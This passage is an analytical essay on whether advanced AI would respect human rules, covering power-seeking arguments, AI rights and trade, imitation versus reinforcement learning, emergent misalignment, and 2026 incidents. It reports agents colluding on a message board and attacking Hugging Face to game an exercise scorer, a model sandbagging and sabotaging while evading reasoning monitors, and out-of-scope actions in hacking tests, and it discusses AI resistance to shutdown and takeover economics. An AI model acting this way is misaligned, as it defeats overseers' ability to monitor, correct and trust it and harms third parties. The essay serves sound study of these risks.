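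An agent that seeks power doesn't necessarily want to take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each friend therefore has complete power over the order. People compete for power when they want different toppings and won't give way.

#### Counting goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues also count goals in their influential mathematical argument for power-seeking. They model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. If you reassign the rewards among the states in every possible way, the agent's best choice under most assignments is to go somewhere with more options.

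Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland. If real agents would go there, engineers could easily make them safe. If they would instead recognise that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of options doesn't predict what they will do, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

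Nobody trains an AI by picking its goals at random, and Tarsney says he hasn't shown that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random. As with the orthogonality thesis, predicting what a real AI would do requires knowing how people trained it.

### Rights and trade for machines

An agent that expects to fare badly even if it keeps the rules has little to lose by breaking them. Suppose the AI in the model expects its owner to replace it soon however well it behaves, so that cooperating is worth −90. The threshold then falls from 85 per cent to about 8 per cent.

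Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law puts people and capable AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by trying to defeat the other, although both would be better off at peace. Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would rather have an AI whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the company has a reason to reprogram it or switch it off. The AI has a reason to resist, because either would stop it achieving its goals.

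Threatening the AI with punishment would add little deterrence, since it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also think that giving AIs a right not to be switched off would not be enough. People could not credibly promise to keep honouring the right as AIs became more capable, and it would benefit AIs only at people's expense.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People and AIs could then make ordinary bargains, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. A peace treaty could not be one of these contracts, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue for the breach. But both sides gain from each trade, and Salib and Goldstein expect the value of all future trade to exceed what either could gain by winning a war. An AI with property would also have something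 to lose, so fines could deter it.

In the model, the proposal makes cooperation worth more, but it might also make an AI rich enough to improve its chance of taking over. If trade raised the value of cooperation to 28 but the AI's wealth raised its chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent, breaking the rules would be worth 28.7 and the AI would do it. Salib and Goldstein think this danger is smaller than it seems. Their proposal is also for AIs of moderate, roughly human-level power, and they accept that a system strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from us.

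AIs may also come to run the legal system that is supposed to protect people. *Superintelligence and Law*, a forthcoming article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts, and will also write, interpret and administer law. The security of a person's contract with an AI would then depend on how willing other AIs were to enforce it.

#### Laws that leave people out

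Yudkowsky and Soares reply to arguments of this kind in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They think that several superintelligent AIs could agree to respect one another's property without agreeing to respect ours. One AI need not distrust another for taking things from people, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hens.

AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds to check whether they can trust each other, or jointly build a new AI to represent them. People could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from a trick. In Gauthier's terms, AIs could read one another's dispositions well enough for honesty to benefit them, but only in dealings with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a single AI might dominate the world, leaving it no equals to make rules with.

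They compare human property rights in such a world to the property rights of mice in a city where the law gives mice most of the property. The mice make decisions by running across a board, and people have to carry out those decisions. They don't claim to know when or how this arrangement would end, but they expect the people to end up with nearly all the power.

Unlike mice, people could make contracts with an AI and do useful work for it for pay, at least for a while. Strong people also respect the property of some who can't defend it. If a two-year-old inherits a house, the neighbours don't take it, partly because a court that allowed it would make every other owner nervous. AIs that used the same banks and land registries as people might similarly make their own property less secure if they excluded people from the law.

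The comparison with the child is only partly reassuring, because adults care about children and were once children themselves. European settlers had little trouble keeping strict property laws among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

### When trade protects the weaker side

Salib and Goldstein expect people to still have something to sell even if AIs become better at every task, because of *comparative advantage*: two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, as long as its advantage is proportionally larger in some tasks than in others.

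Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 1,000 machine designs or refine 10 kilograms of zinc, while a person can produce one design or refine one kilogram. The AI gives up 100 designs for each kilogram it refines, but the person gives up only one. If the AI trades the person 10 designs for each kilogram, it gives up a tenth as many designs as it would by refining the zinc itself, and the person gets ten times as many designs as they could produce alone.

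The principle shows that both sides can gain from trading, but not that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. In the early twentieth century, the United States had more than 25 million horses and mules. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over most of their work, it had about 3 million. The horses could still pull carts, but for most owners the work was no longer worth the cost of the feed.

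The example also assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If it could cheaply build another machine to refine zinc, it would not have to give up any designs, and it would pay a person no more than the machine cost to run. People also take up land and energy. If the resources that keep one person alive could run equipment that refines three kilograms an hour, an AI that cared only about zinc would rather use them to run the equipment.

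The principle also assumes that nobody steals. A gain from trade is a reason to trade instead of doing nothing, but trade would keep a powerful AI honest only if it were worth more to the AI than taking everything.

### An AI that taxes people instead of robbing them

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) compares trade with theft for an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. The AI buys the zinc if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson then weakens people's position step by step.

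First he supposes that people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory. If the AI takes everything they have, they leave, and it loses the zinc it could have taken from them later. A patient AI therefore takes only part of what they have.

Next he supposes that there is nowhere to go. The AI still has an interest in how much people produce, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce much again. Let S be what it gets from taking everything in the first period, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in every period by taking a moderate share. With δ standing for its patience, as in the model of the two flatmates, it prefers to tax people if:

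δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With S at 100, T at 40 and s at 10, the AI has to value the next period at least two-thirds as much as this one to have reason to keep the rules. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. He therefore warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some safety researchers have proposed to make them less likely to seek power, could make them more destructive.

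In the last case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People can respond by producing only what they need to survive, because the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made. If the AI values later gains highly enough, it pays people in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't credibly threaten to punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient.

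This result depends on the AI needing people to produce the zinc. Suppose that after taking everything, it could run the mines with its own machines and get 50 in each later period, more than the 40 it would get from taxing people. By the formula, taxing would then be the better choice only if the AI's patience were at least 1.2. Patience in the model is always below 1, so the AI would rob people however patient it was. A more patient AI would have even more to gain from robbing them, because it would value the mines' future output more.

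The peaceful outcomes can also be grim. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and expects a patient AI to give enslaved people food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive. When the AI skims or taxes, it takes what it likes and leaves enough to keep people working. It spares them without obeying their laws, so even if Thompson is right, these cases don't support the argument from clever people.

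Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing people own but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might be able to pay it to pollute less, though they would need to have something it wanted.

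## Whether AI trained on human behaviour would share human restraint

If an AI became too strong for anyone to stop and needed nothing from people, only its own scruples would restrain it. Nobody knows how to write scruples into a program, but engineers may have copied some into today's language models without meaning to, because the models learned most of what they know from text written by people, most of whom followed most rules.

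### Two ways to learn the same job

Language models get their abilities from two sources, one of which is *imitative learning*, or training a system to predict what people would say or do and then to do the same. The model learns to predict each next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing, and training adjusts it when a prediction is wrong. Companies then add examples of good answers, many written by paid experts.

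The other source is reinforcement learning, which rewards results that a person or an automatic check approves. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* repeats LeCun's 2016 comparison of learning to a cake, in which learning by prediction is the bulk, learning from worked examples is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. It adds that reinforcement learning now takes up a growing share of the computing.

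Suppose the building firm asks an AI to fix its payroll program, which miscalculates overtime. Twenty automatic tests compare the program's payslips with correct ones, and the firm forbids anyone to change a test to make it pass.

Suppose an AI is asked to fix a program that fails its tests. If it relies on imitation, it does what a skilled programmer would probably do, which is to correct the faulty line and leave the tests alone. An AI that learned only from reward has tried thousands of repairs in training and kept the habits that made tests pass. Correcting the faulty line makes these tests pass, so it makes the same correction, and the owner can't tell from the result which kind of AI he has.

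Suppose that test 14 contains a mistake, so no honest repair can pass it. The imitator would probably leave a note saying that the test looks wrong, though it may occasionally change the test quietly, as some programmers would. For the AI that learned from reward, changing the test is another way to pass. If its trainers withheld the reward whenever they caught it doing this, it may have learned only to avoid changes they would notice.

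### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes, who proposed the idea of approval reward, thinks a superintelligence would behave like the second AI. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he predicts that by default it would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its aims, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

He begins with an AI that could run innovative companies for years or found new sciences. Random actions would never achieve this, so there must be some explanation of how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people, or it is a *consequentialist agent*, a system that chooses actions by searching for those that bring about the outcomes it wants. (This is separate from the ethical theory called consequentialism.) His argument then runs:

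1. If AI keeps drawing its ability from imitation, it will stay about as restrained as people, but it will never get far beyond what people already know.
2. If AI draws its ability from searching for whatever works, it can go far beyond people, but it will be ruthless by default.
3. A superintelligence has to go far beyond people.
4. So a superintelligence will be ruthless, unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

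Byrnes has no objection to ruthless systems that play chess or design chips, but he worries about those whose aims involve people. A system whose goal is to make someone happy will look for whatever makes that most likely, which might mean drugging them by force. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Evolution prevented this in humans by giving them social instincts. Byrnes hopes programmers can do something similar for AI, but he says nobody knows how.

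In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argued that companies can easily get helpful and honest behaviour from language models because the models imitate people. If he is right, today's AI resembles a well-behaved clever person because it copies such people, and the resemblance will end before AI becomes superintelligent.

One reader objected that people also learn from things that surprise them, which involves neither imitation nor a search for results. For example, someone can notice that a shop shuts early on Wednesdays without copying anyone or pursuing a goal. The list is therefore incomplete as an account of learning. But Byrnes is asking how an AI chooses its actions, and knowing when a shop shuts isn't enough to decide whether to go there.

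### Whether imitation stops near the human level

Byrnes's main support for step 1 is a thought experiment. People 30,000 years ago had no science to copy, yet they and their descendants invented writing, mathematics and industry. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks they would not make comparable progress.

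He reasons that notes alone would not be enough, because language models struggle with a large body of connected ideas that is unlike anything in their training. The models would have to keep changing themselves to absorb what they discovered, and would need a way to decide which ideas to keep. Errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right. If they instead kept whatever worked, they would be learning from results, and after enough centuries little of the original human influence would remain.

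Victor Levoso, commenting on the essay, replied that people invent things, so a perfect imitator of people would too. A model that fails in the box is therefore a poor imitator, and better training might fix that. Levoso asked whether a model could learn by imitation both how people invent and the social instincts that keep inventors from being ruthless.

Byrnes answered with an imaginary student called Joe. He thinks a model can imitate Joe before or after a month of studying an abstract branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not well enough to learn a subject that nobody has invented yet.

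Levoso also wondered whether people who could remember only the past hour might still invent anything, given good enough notes. Byrnes thought not, and pictured a line of people from before the invention of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, who each work for an hour and pass on their notes. Soon each newcomer would need far more than an hour to understand what the others had found, so nobody would add anything.

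Both men were arguing from intuition, and nobody has run the experiment. OpenAI's later 722 mathematical manuscripts show that a model can add to mathematics. They don't refute Byrnes, because a model can prove new theorems with existing concepts. But his prediction is about centuries of unaided progress, and an AI could become very powerful without that.

Step 3 is also weaker than it looks, because an AI might need only speed and many copies to be superintelligent. Ten thousand perfect imitations of Ruth, each working at 50 times her speed, would outdo any accounting firm without having a thought she could not have had. If Ruth is honest, they should be too, at least in situations like hers.

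### Whether copied restraint would survive great power

The qualification matters because an imitator also copies what people do in other situations. Another of Byrnes's readers pointed out that many people who are not sociopaths become ruthless when they have a lot of power and can get away with it. An AI predicting what a person would do as the unchallenged ruler of a country could draw on many examples of dictators.

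Some AIs trained to imitate people have behaved badly even when they had very little power. Byrnes cites the 2023 Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which he says was trained without any reinforcement learning. He considers it badly misaligned, but with "a very human flavor of craziness".

Companies try to deal with this by selecting a good character from the many that a model can imitate. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that a few dozen examples may be enough to make a model helpful and harmless, since the model already has those concepts from human text. But the essay calls this approach risky for a superintelligence, because the theory behind it doesn't fully explain how even current AI behaves.

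In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes considers the more ambitious plan of deliberately building something like human social instincts into a machine. He went back and forth for a long time on whether these instincts would survive an extreme difference in power, and presents the problem as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. He pictures this because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could make plans in which getting caught was not even slightly plausible. If it also wanted admiration, it could get more by altering people's brains than by deserving it.

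The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can gain anything by brainwashing a cartoon character. He adds that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader chosen because he turned out well is weak evidence, and Lee still had to deal with voters and stronger countries. The cartoon character example is a better argument because it shows that pride can work without an audience, though it doesn't show that pride would last for centuries in a mind that never met an equal.

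### Systems that mix both sources

Current models combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so the choice between the two may be less stark than Byrnes suggests. Levoso suggested that optimists could expect this mixture to produce a system that searches for results but has human-like goals, because it began by imitating people. Byrnes can't rule this out in principle, since he describes humans as consequentialist agents whose social instincts keep them from being ruthless. The dispute is about whether the human-like goals would last as companies add more reinforcement learning.

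In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes argues that large language models (LLMs) still learn much more from imitating human text than from reinforcement learning (RL). He estimates that even if RL used half of the computing in training, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information. A model learns something from each word of human text, whereas a long attempt at a problem in RL may produce only a single verdict of right or wrong.

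He illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Imitation might raise a model's chance of doing some task from practically nothing to 0.1 per cent, and reinforcement learning might then raise it to 90 per cent. Imitation would have doubled the chance about 322 times and reinforcement learning about 10 times, but those last 10 doublings would turn a useless model into a useful one.

Byrnes also points to the reasoning that models write out while working on a problem. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so a lot of it should make the reasoning drift into gibberish, but the reasoning is still mostly readable.

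Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds have had mixed results. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that when a model with this training could solve a problem, the same model without it generally could too, given up to about a thousand attempts. Liu and colleagues reported the same year that on some tasks the model without this training failed however many attempts it had.

Byrnes suspects that long tasks explain the second result. If a task takes 20 correct steps and a model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, it will practically never finish. If that rises to 95 per cent, it will finish about 36 per cent of the time, even though it has learned no new method. He warns that all of these experiments used older, openly available models, and companies have since relied more on reinforcement learning.

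Even if Byrnes is right about where a model's abilities come from, its motives may have a different source. A reader of his July essay pointed out that a model's goals might take up very little information but matter more than everything else, while knowledge such as which pastry a bakery is famous for has no bearing on safety. Reinforcement learning could change what a model uses its knowledge for while leaving nearly all of that knowledge untouched. Byrnes mostly agreed. He thinks the small amount of reinforcement learning so far has already caused obvious problems, and he expects more of it to dilute whatever niceness the models got from people.

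A more optimistic commenter on the February essay thought it more than 50 per cent likely that companies could prevent this by training a model's character throughout its development. A model that starts with decent values might also use them to interpret new experience, as people do.

Suppose each round of training replaces a tenth of what shapes a model's behaviour. If every round rewards only results, the original human influence falls to about 12 per cent after 20 rounds and eventually to almost nothing. If a fifth of each round instead trains good character, decent influences never fall below a fifth of the total.

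Real training isn't this tidy, and a fifth might not be enough if the other four-fifths had the opposite effect. Character training may also reward only the conduct that trainers can see, which was Byrnes's objection to rewarding a robot for following rules. But the calculation shows that dilution depends on what companies choose to put into each round.

A mixed model might also have several faults at once. According to *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), different training objectives lead to different kinds of bad behaviour, which can exist together. For example, the payroll AI might both sulk like a person and tamper with test 14.

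### Alien drives behind humanlike behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that copying people's behaviour gives a machine people's motives. Training rewards a system for what it does, and many different drives could lead to the same behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants and gave them tastes and desires that usually led to descendants at the time. Those same tastes and desires later led people to invent ice cream and condoms. Similarly, an AI's drives might produce helpful behaviour in training and very different behaviour once the AI had more options.

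The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, puts their argument roughly like this:

1. Anything like current training will give an AI a tangle of alien drives that happened to earn high reward.
2. The world that such an AI would most want would be almost worthless to people.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and make it the way it wanted.
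4. So if people build a superintelligence with such methods, the result will be a world almost worthless to people.

Their machine would have goals that nobody would have thought of, whereas the one Byrnes describes could have a goal that anyone would understand, such as making people happy, and pursue it without scruple.

Carlsmith isn't sure that step 1 is true. A language model learns concepts such as honesty early, from human writing, so later training can build motives around human concepts. Evolution could not have made early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. He also says that AIs that have deceived people or resisted shutdown have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task. He thinks that anyone who counts strange behaviour in new situations as evidence of alien drives should also count good behaviour there as evidence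 against them.

He still finds it quite plausible that the AI's drives are alien. If they are, its good behaviour would be weaker evidence about its motives than it seems, since Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to behave well in most situations that resemble its training.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that an AI could have some reason to take over the world without having enough reason to do it. In the payment-system example, an AI would weigh that drive against its scruples and the risk of failing. A small desire for more would lead it to take over only if it had almost no reason not to, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume this.

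### An AI that is safe without being humanlike

Carlsmith's main reply would work even if step 1 were true. He accepts that an AI trying to shape the whole future by its own values would need almost exactly the right values, but nobody has to build such an AI. He wants one that follows instructions and rejects *rogue* actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, and he thinks an AI could do this with motives quite unlike a person's.

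The motives he has in mind apply to actions rather than outcomes. An AI with a rule against lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie and, if it is, doesn't say it. It would not tell one lie today to avoid telling five tomorrow, whereas an AI whose goal was to minimize the number of lies might.

Carlsmith thinks that rejecting rogue actions is more like recognising cats than like producing the most catlike image possible. Image-recognition programs don't classify cats the way people do, and altered pictures that would fool nobody can fool them, but they still recognise most cats in new pictures. Producing the most catlike image would be a harder test, because the search could end up wherever the program's criteria for a cat differ most from ours.

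He also imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI is safe as long as the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually faces.

Carlsmith admits that an AI that can pursue long-term results will tend to push against such rules. If it has to make money without breaking the law, it may find a legal way to do something just as harmful. It will override a scruple when the stakes are high if it gives that scruple too little weight, but giving it too much could make the AI useless. An honest AI might also build a dishonest one to lie on its behalf.

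The reply also assumes that good behaviour carries over from situations where an AI can't do serious harm to situations where it can. Developers can train and test an AI only in the safe situations, and the tests mean little if the AI is pretending to behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options.

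Carlsmith thinks the change might be much smaller. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it had no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work, so that it could not tell which cases would be checked. The owner of the building firm could do this by checking ten invoices at random. The method works less well for rare opportunities, because the AI could tell a chance to take control of the tax office from an ordinary invoice.

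Reliability that is good enough for cats may also be far too low for restraint. An AI that rejects 999 harmful opportunities in every 1,000 would take about five out of 5,000. A firm could correct five false invoices, but nobody could correct the harm if even one of the five gave the AI permanent control. Carlsmith agrees that the standard has to be radically higher for AIs that might destroy the world. He hopes that if a few copies went rogue, the many others could help stop them, which requires that the copies don't all fail in the same situation.

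His optimism is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people make the next generation safe. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives, and like Yudkowsky and Soares, he is alarmed that anyone might have to try it. He wrote the essay shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and says he was speaking only for himself.

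### Different machines, different predictions

By June 2026, Byrnes had come to think that both camps were largely right, but about different kinds of AI. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that, without a technical breakthrough, a superintelligence would secretly work against people. He also thinks that researchers who study language models have good reasons to believe that current safety methods are adequate for those models and may remain so. He thinks both views can be true because language models will never become superintelligent.

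He also criticises both sides. Current models are kind and obedient in some settings and hostile or weird in others. He thinks this supports the prediction that future models might turn against people, but not Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that they definitely will. Researchers on the other side, he says, assume that models will somehow learn to build new knowledge on their own, without asking what would guide them. A model would need some standard of success, and he expects that pursuing it would erode what the model learned from people.

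Byrnes credits both sides, but this depends on his belief that language models' abilities have a ceiling, which he states without proving. If reinforcement learning can take them past it, the two camps are making opposite predictions about the same AI. If the ceiling is real, language models might still help invent the kind of AI that replaces them, as Byrnes acknowledges. Their restraint would then protect people only if it led them to refuse the work or warn people about what they were building.

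## How present AI systems behave as they become more capable

Nobody can test Byrnes's or Carlsmith's predictions on a superintelligence, but AI systems have become much more capable within a few years, and researchers can look at how the systems' behavior changed over that time.

The changes in behavior are hard to interpret because companies change how they train their AI systems as well as making them more capable. If the building firm bought a cleverer AI and hired a stricter auditor in the same month, the owner could not tell which had made the books cleaner.

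### Moral answers and the size of the model

The most systematic evidence of improvement comes from *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026). Takemoto tested 75 versions of language models on moral dilemmas. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts). The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about a driverless car that can't avoid killing someone. Each model chose whom to spare in 5,000 or 10,000 imaginary crashes, which varied in nine ways, including the potential victims' ages, how many there were and whether they were crossing legally.

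Takemoto calculated how much each of the nine factors changed a model's choices and compared the results with those for people. Suppose there were only two factors. Being young raises someone's chance of being spared by 40 percentage points in people's answers and 10 in the model's, and crossing legally raises it by 20 points in people's answers and 60 in the model's. The gaps are 30 and 40 points, so the distance between the model and people is √(30² + 40²), or 50 points.

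Larger models were closer to people. The distance was proportional to the model's size raised to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer. On this trend, a model would have to be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially if they were small.

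An earlier study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, compared 52 models and also found that larger models made moral judgments closer to people's, at least among openly published models. But newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models gave too much weight to particular principles.

Takemoto's results can't rule out Myers and Everett's view that this agreement comes mostly from safety training, because he preferred models that companies had already trained to follow instructions. He had good reason to, since models without that training often give unreliable answers to such questions. He also allowed for differences between model families, and found that release date explained nothing more once he accounted for a model's size. But 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which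 left little time for training methods to change, and a company may well train its largest model most carefully.

A model that agrees with people is also not necessarily right. The nine factors include sex, physical fitness and social status. If people tend to save an executive before a homeless man, a model that ignored status would be rated as further from human morality.

A model also loses nothing by answering the Moral Machine's questions about an imaginary car. Martin, the invented professor who explains ethics superbly but steals from a charity, would probably do very well on them.

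### Bad conduct without greater ability

If training matters more than ability, training should be able to change a model's behavior without making it more capable. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI.

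Afterwards they asked the model about unrelated subjects. On a small set of selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful, including claims that AIs should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers much less often.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That version hardly ever gave hostile answers. Both versions had learned to write the same code, so a difference in skill can't explain the difference in conduct. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

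Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules to look for a model that learned the narrow lesson equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. They could also use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward, so some of the weakness may already have been there.

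These experiments count against the idea that a capable model's good conduct comes from its intelligence, since training on a few thousand examples was enough to spoil it. They also offer some hope that teaching a model to treat users well might improve its conduct more broadly, because learning to wrong them in one way made it worse in many others. But Betley and colleagues mostly measured what the model said, and a model that talks about enslaving people may be no more likely than other models to attempt it.

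### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

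OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises in which an AI has to break into a program through a particular weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found a place where they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

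Few of the other 500 seem to have refused. While the attack was spreading, 533 agents were active on the board and over 90 per cent of them joined in, so at most about 50 held back. The other 450 or so that never took part were not active on the board then. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part. Another kept using stolen credentials but stopped short of shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

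To find out what the agents wanted, Wijk and colleagues had an AI sort the reasons that 100 of them gave in the busiest hour for joining:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the scorer, the program that marked the exercises | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get computing infrastructure or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
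| To help the other agents | 21 |

Many agents gave more than one reason, and the table leaves out some of the less common ones. Hostility towards Hugging Face or people in general was not among the reasons. The agents were trying to pass their exercises and thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how to fool the scorer. Two-thirds also wanted access simply because it might be useful, as Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence would suggest.

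The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One decided to go on, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents could therefore recognise that the attack was wrong, but this rarely stopped them. People in the traffic-light experiments resisted a bad example much more often. The comparison is rough because most of the agents were copies of one model with similar exercises, so their 700 decisions to join were more like one choice repeated many times than like 700 people's choices.

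Carlsmith hoped that if a few copies of an AI went rogue, the others would help to stop them. None of the agents here alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it. But many agents made sacrifices for one another, such as running experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this behavior.

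Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it may have made mistakes or described the agents too charitably. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

They also didn't compare the agents with weaker models, so the incident can't show that conduct gets worse as ability grows. But it does show that a familiar fault can have larger effects in a more capable agent. The agent that played CoastRunners also pursued its score in a way nobody intended, but it could only drive a boat in circles.

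### OpenAI's claims for its next model

OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after the attack and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as both more capable than Sol and better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its makers intend. In OpenAI's simulation, based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Astra was also less likely to make unauthorised payments, lose data or get round controls in realistic workplace tests.

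*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent.

OpenAI credits the improvement to changes in its training, including the data the model first learned from and how it graded the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. So the results suggest that a company can make a more capable model behave better, at least in its own tests, but not that the extra capability caused the improvement.

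Astra's conduct is also harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. It found that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI notes that it found this mostly by instructing the model to hide.

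Even so, because Astra is harder to monitor, a fall in the number of flags doesn't by itself show that it behaves better. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitors flag 60 of those cases. If Astra also misbehaves 100 times but its misbehavior is harder to detect, the monitors might flag only 30. The number of flags would halve even though the conduct was no better. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra improved, so the difficulty of monitoring is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

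A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the model's testing, and six days later added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in every setting. The company asked readers to consider the failures that remained, the limits of monitoring and the evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested.

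OpenAI uses the word *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and *oversight gaming* for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. A student who wonders what the examiner is looking for is metagaming. If she learns that the examiner marks only the first page, so she writes nonsense on the rest, she is oversight gaming. More capable models should be better at recognising tests, so their scores could improve faster than their conduct.

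### Independent tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several companies. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested for hacking ability cheated at least some of the time. AISI counts a model as cheating when it takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its task's goal. One model, Sol, tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests.

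Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of AISI's test agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times and found 19 out-of-scope actions, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These percentages are not very reliable, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The two models also come from different companies and had different training, so the difference between their results is weak evidence about the effect of ability.

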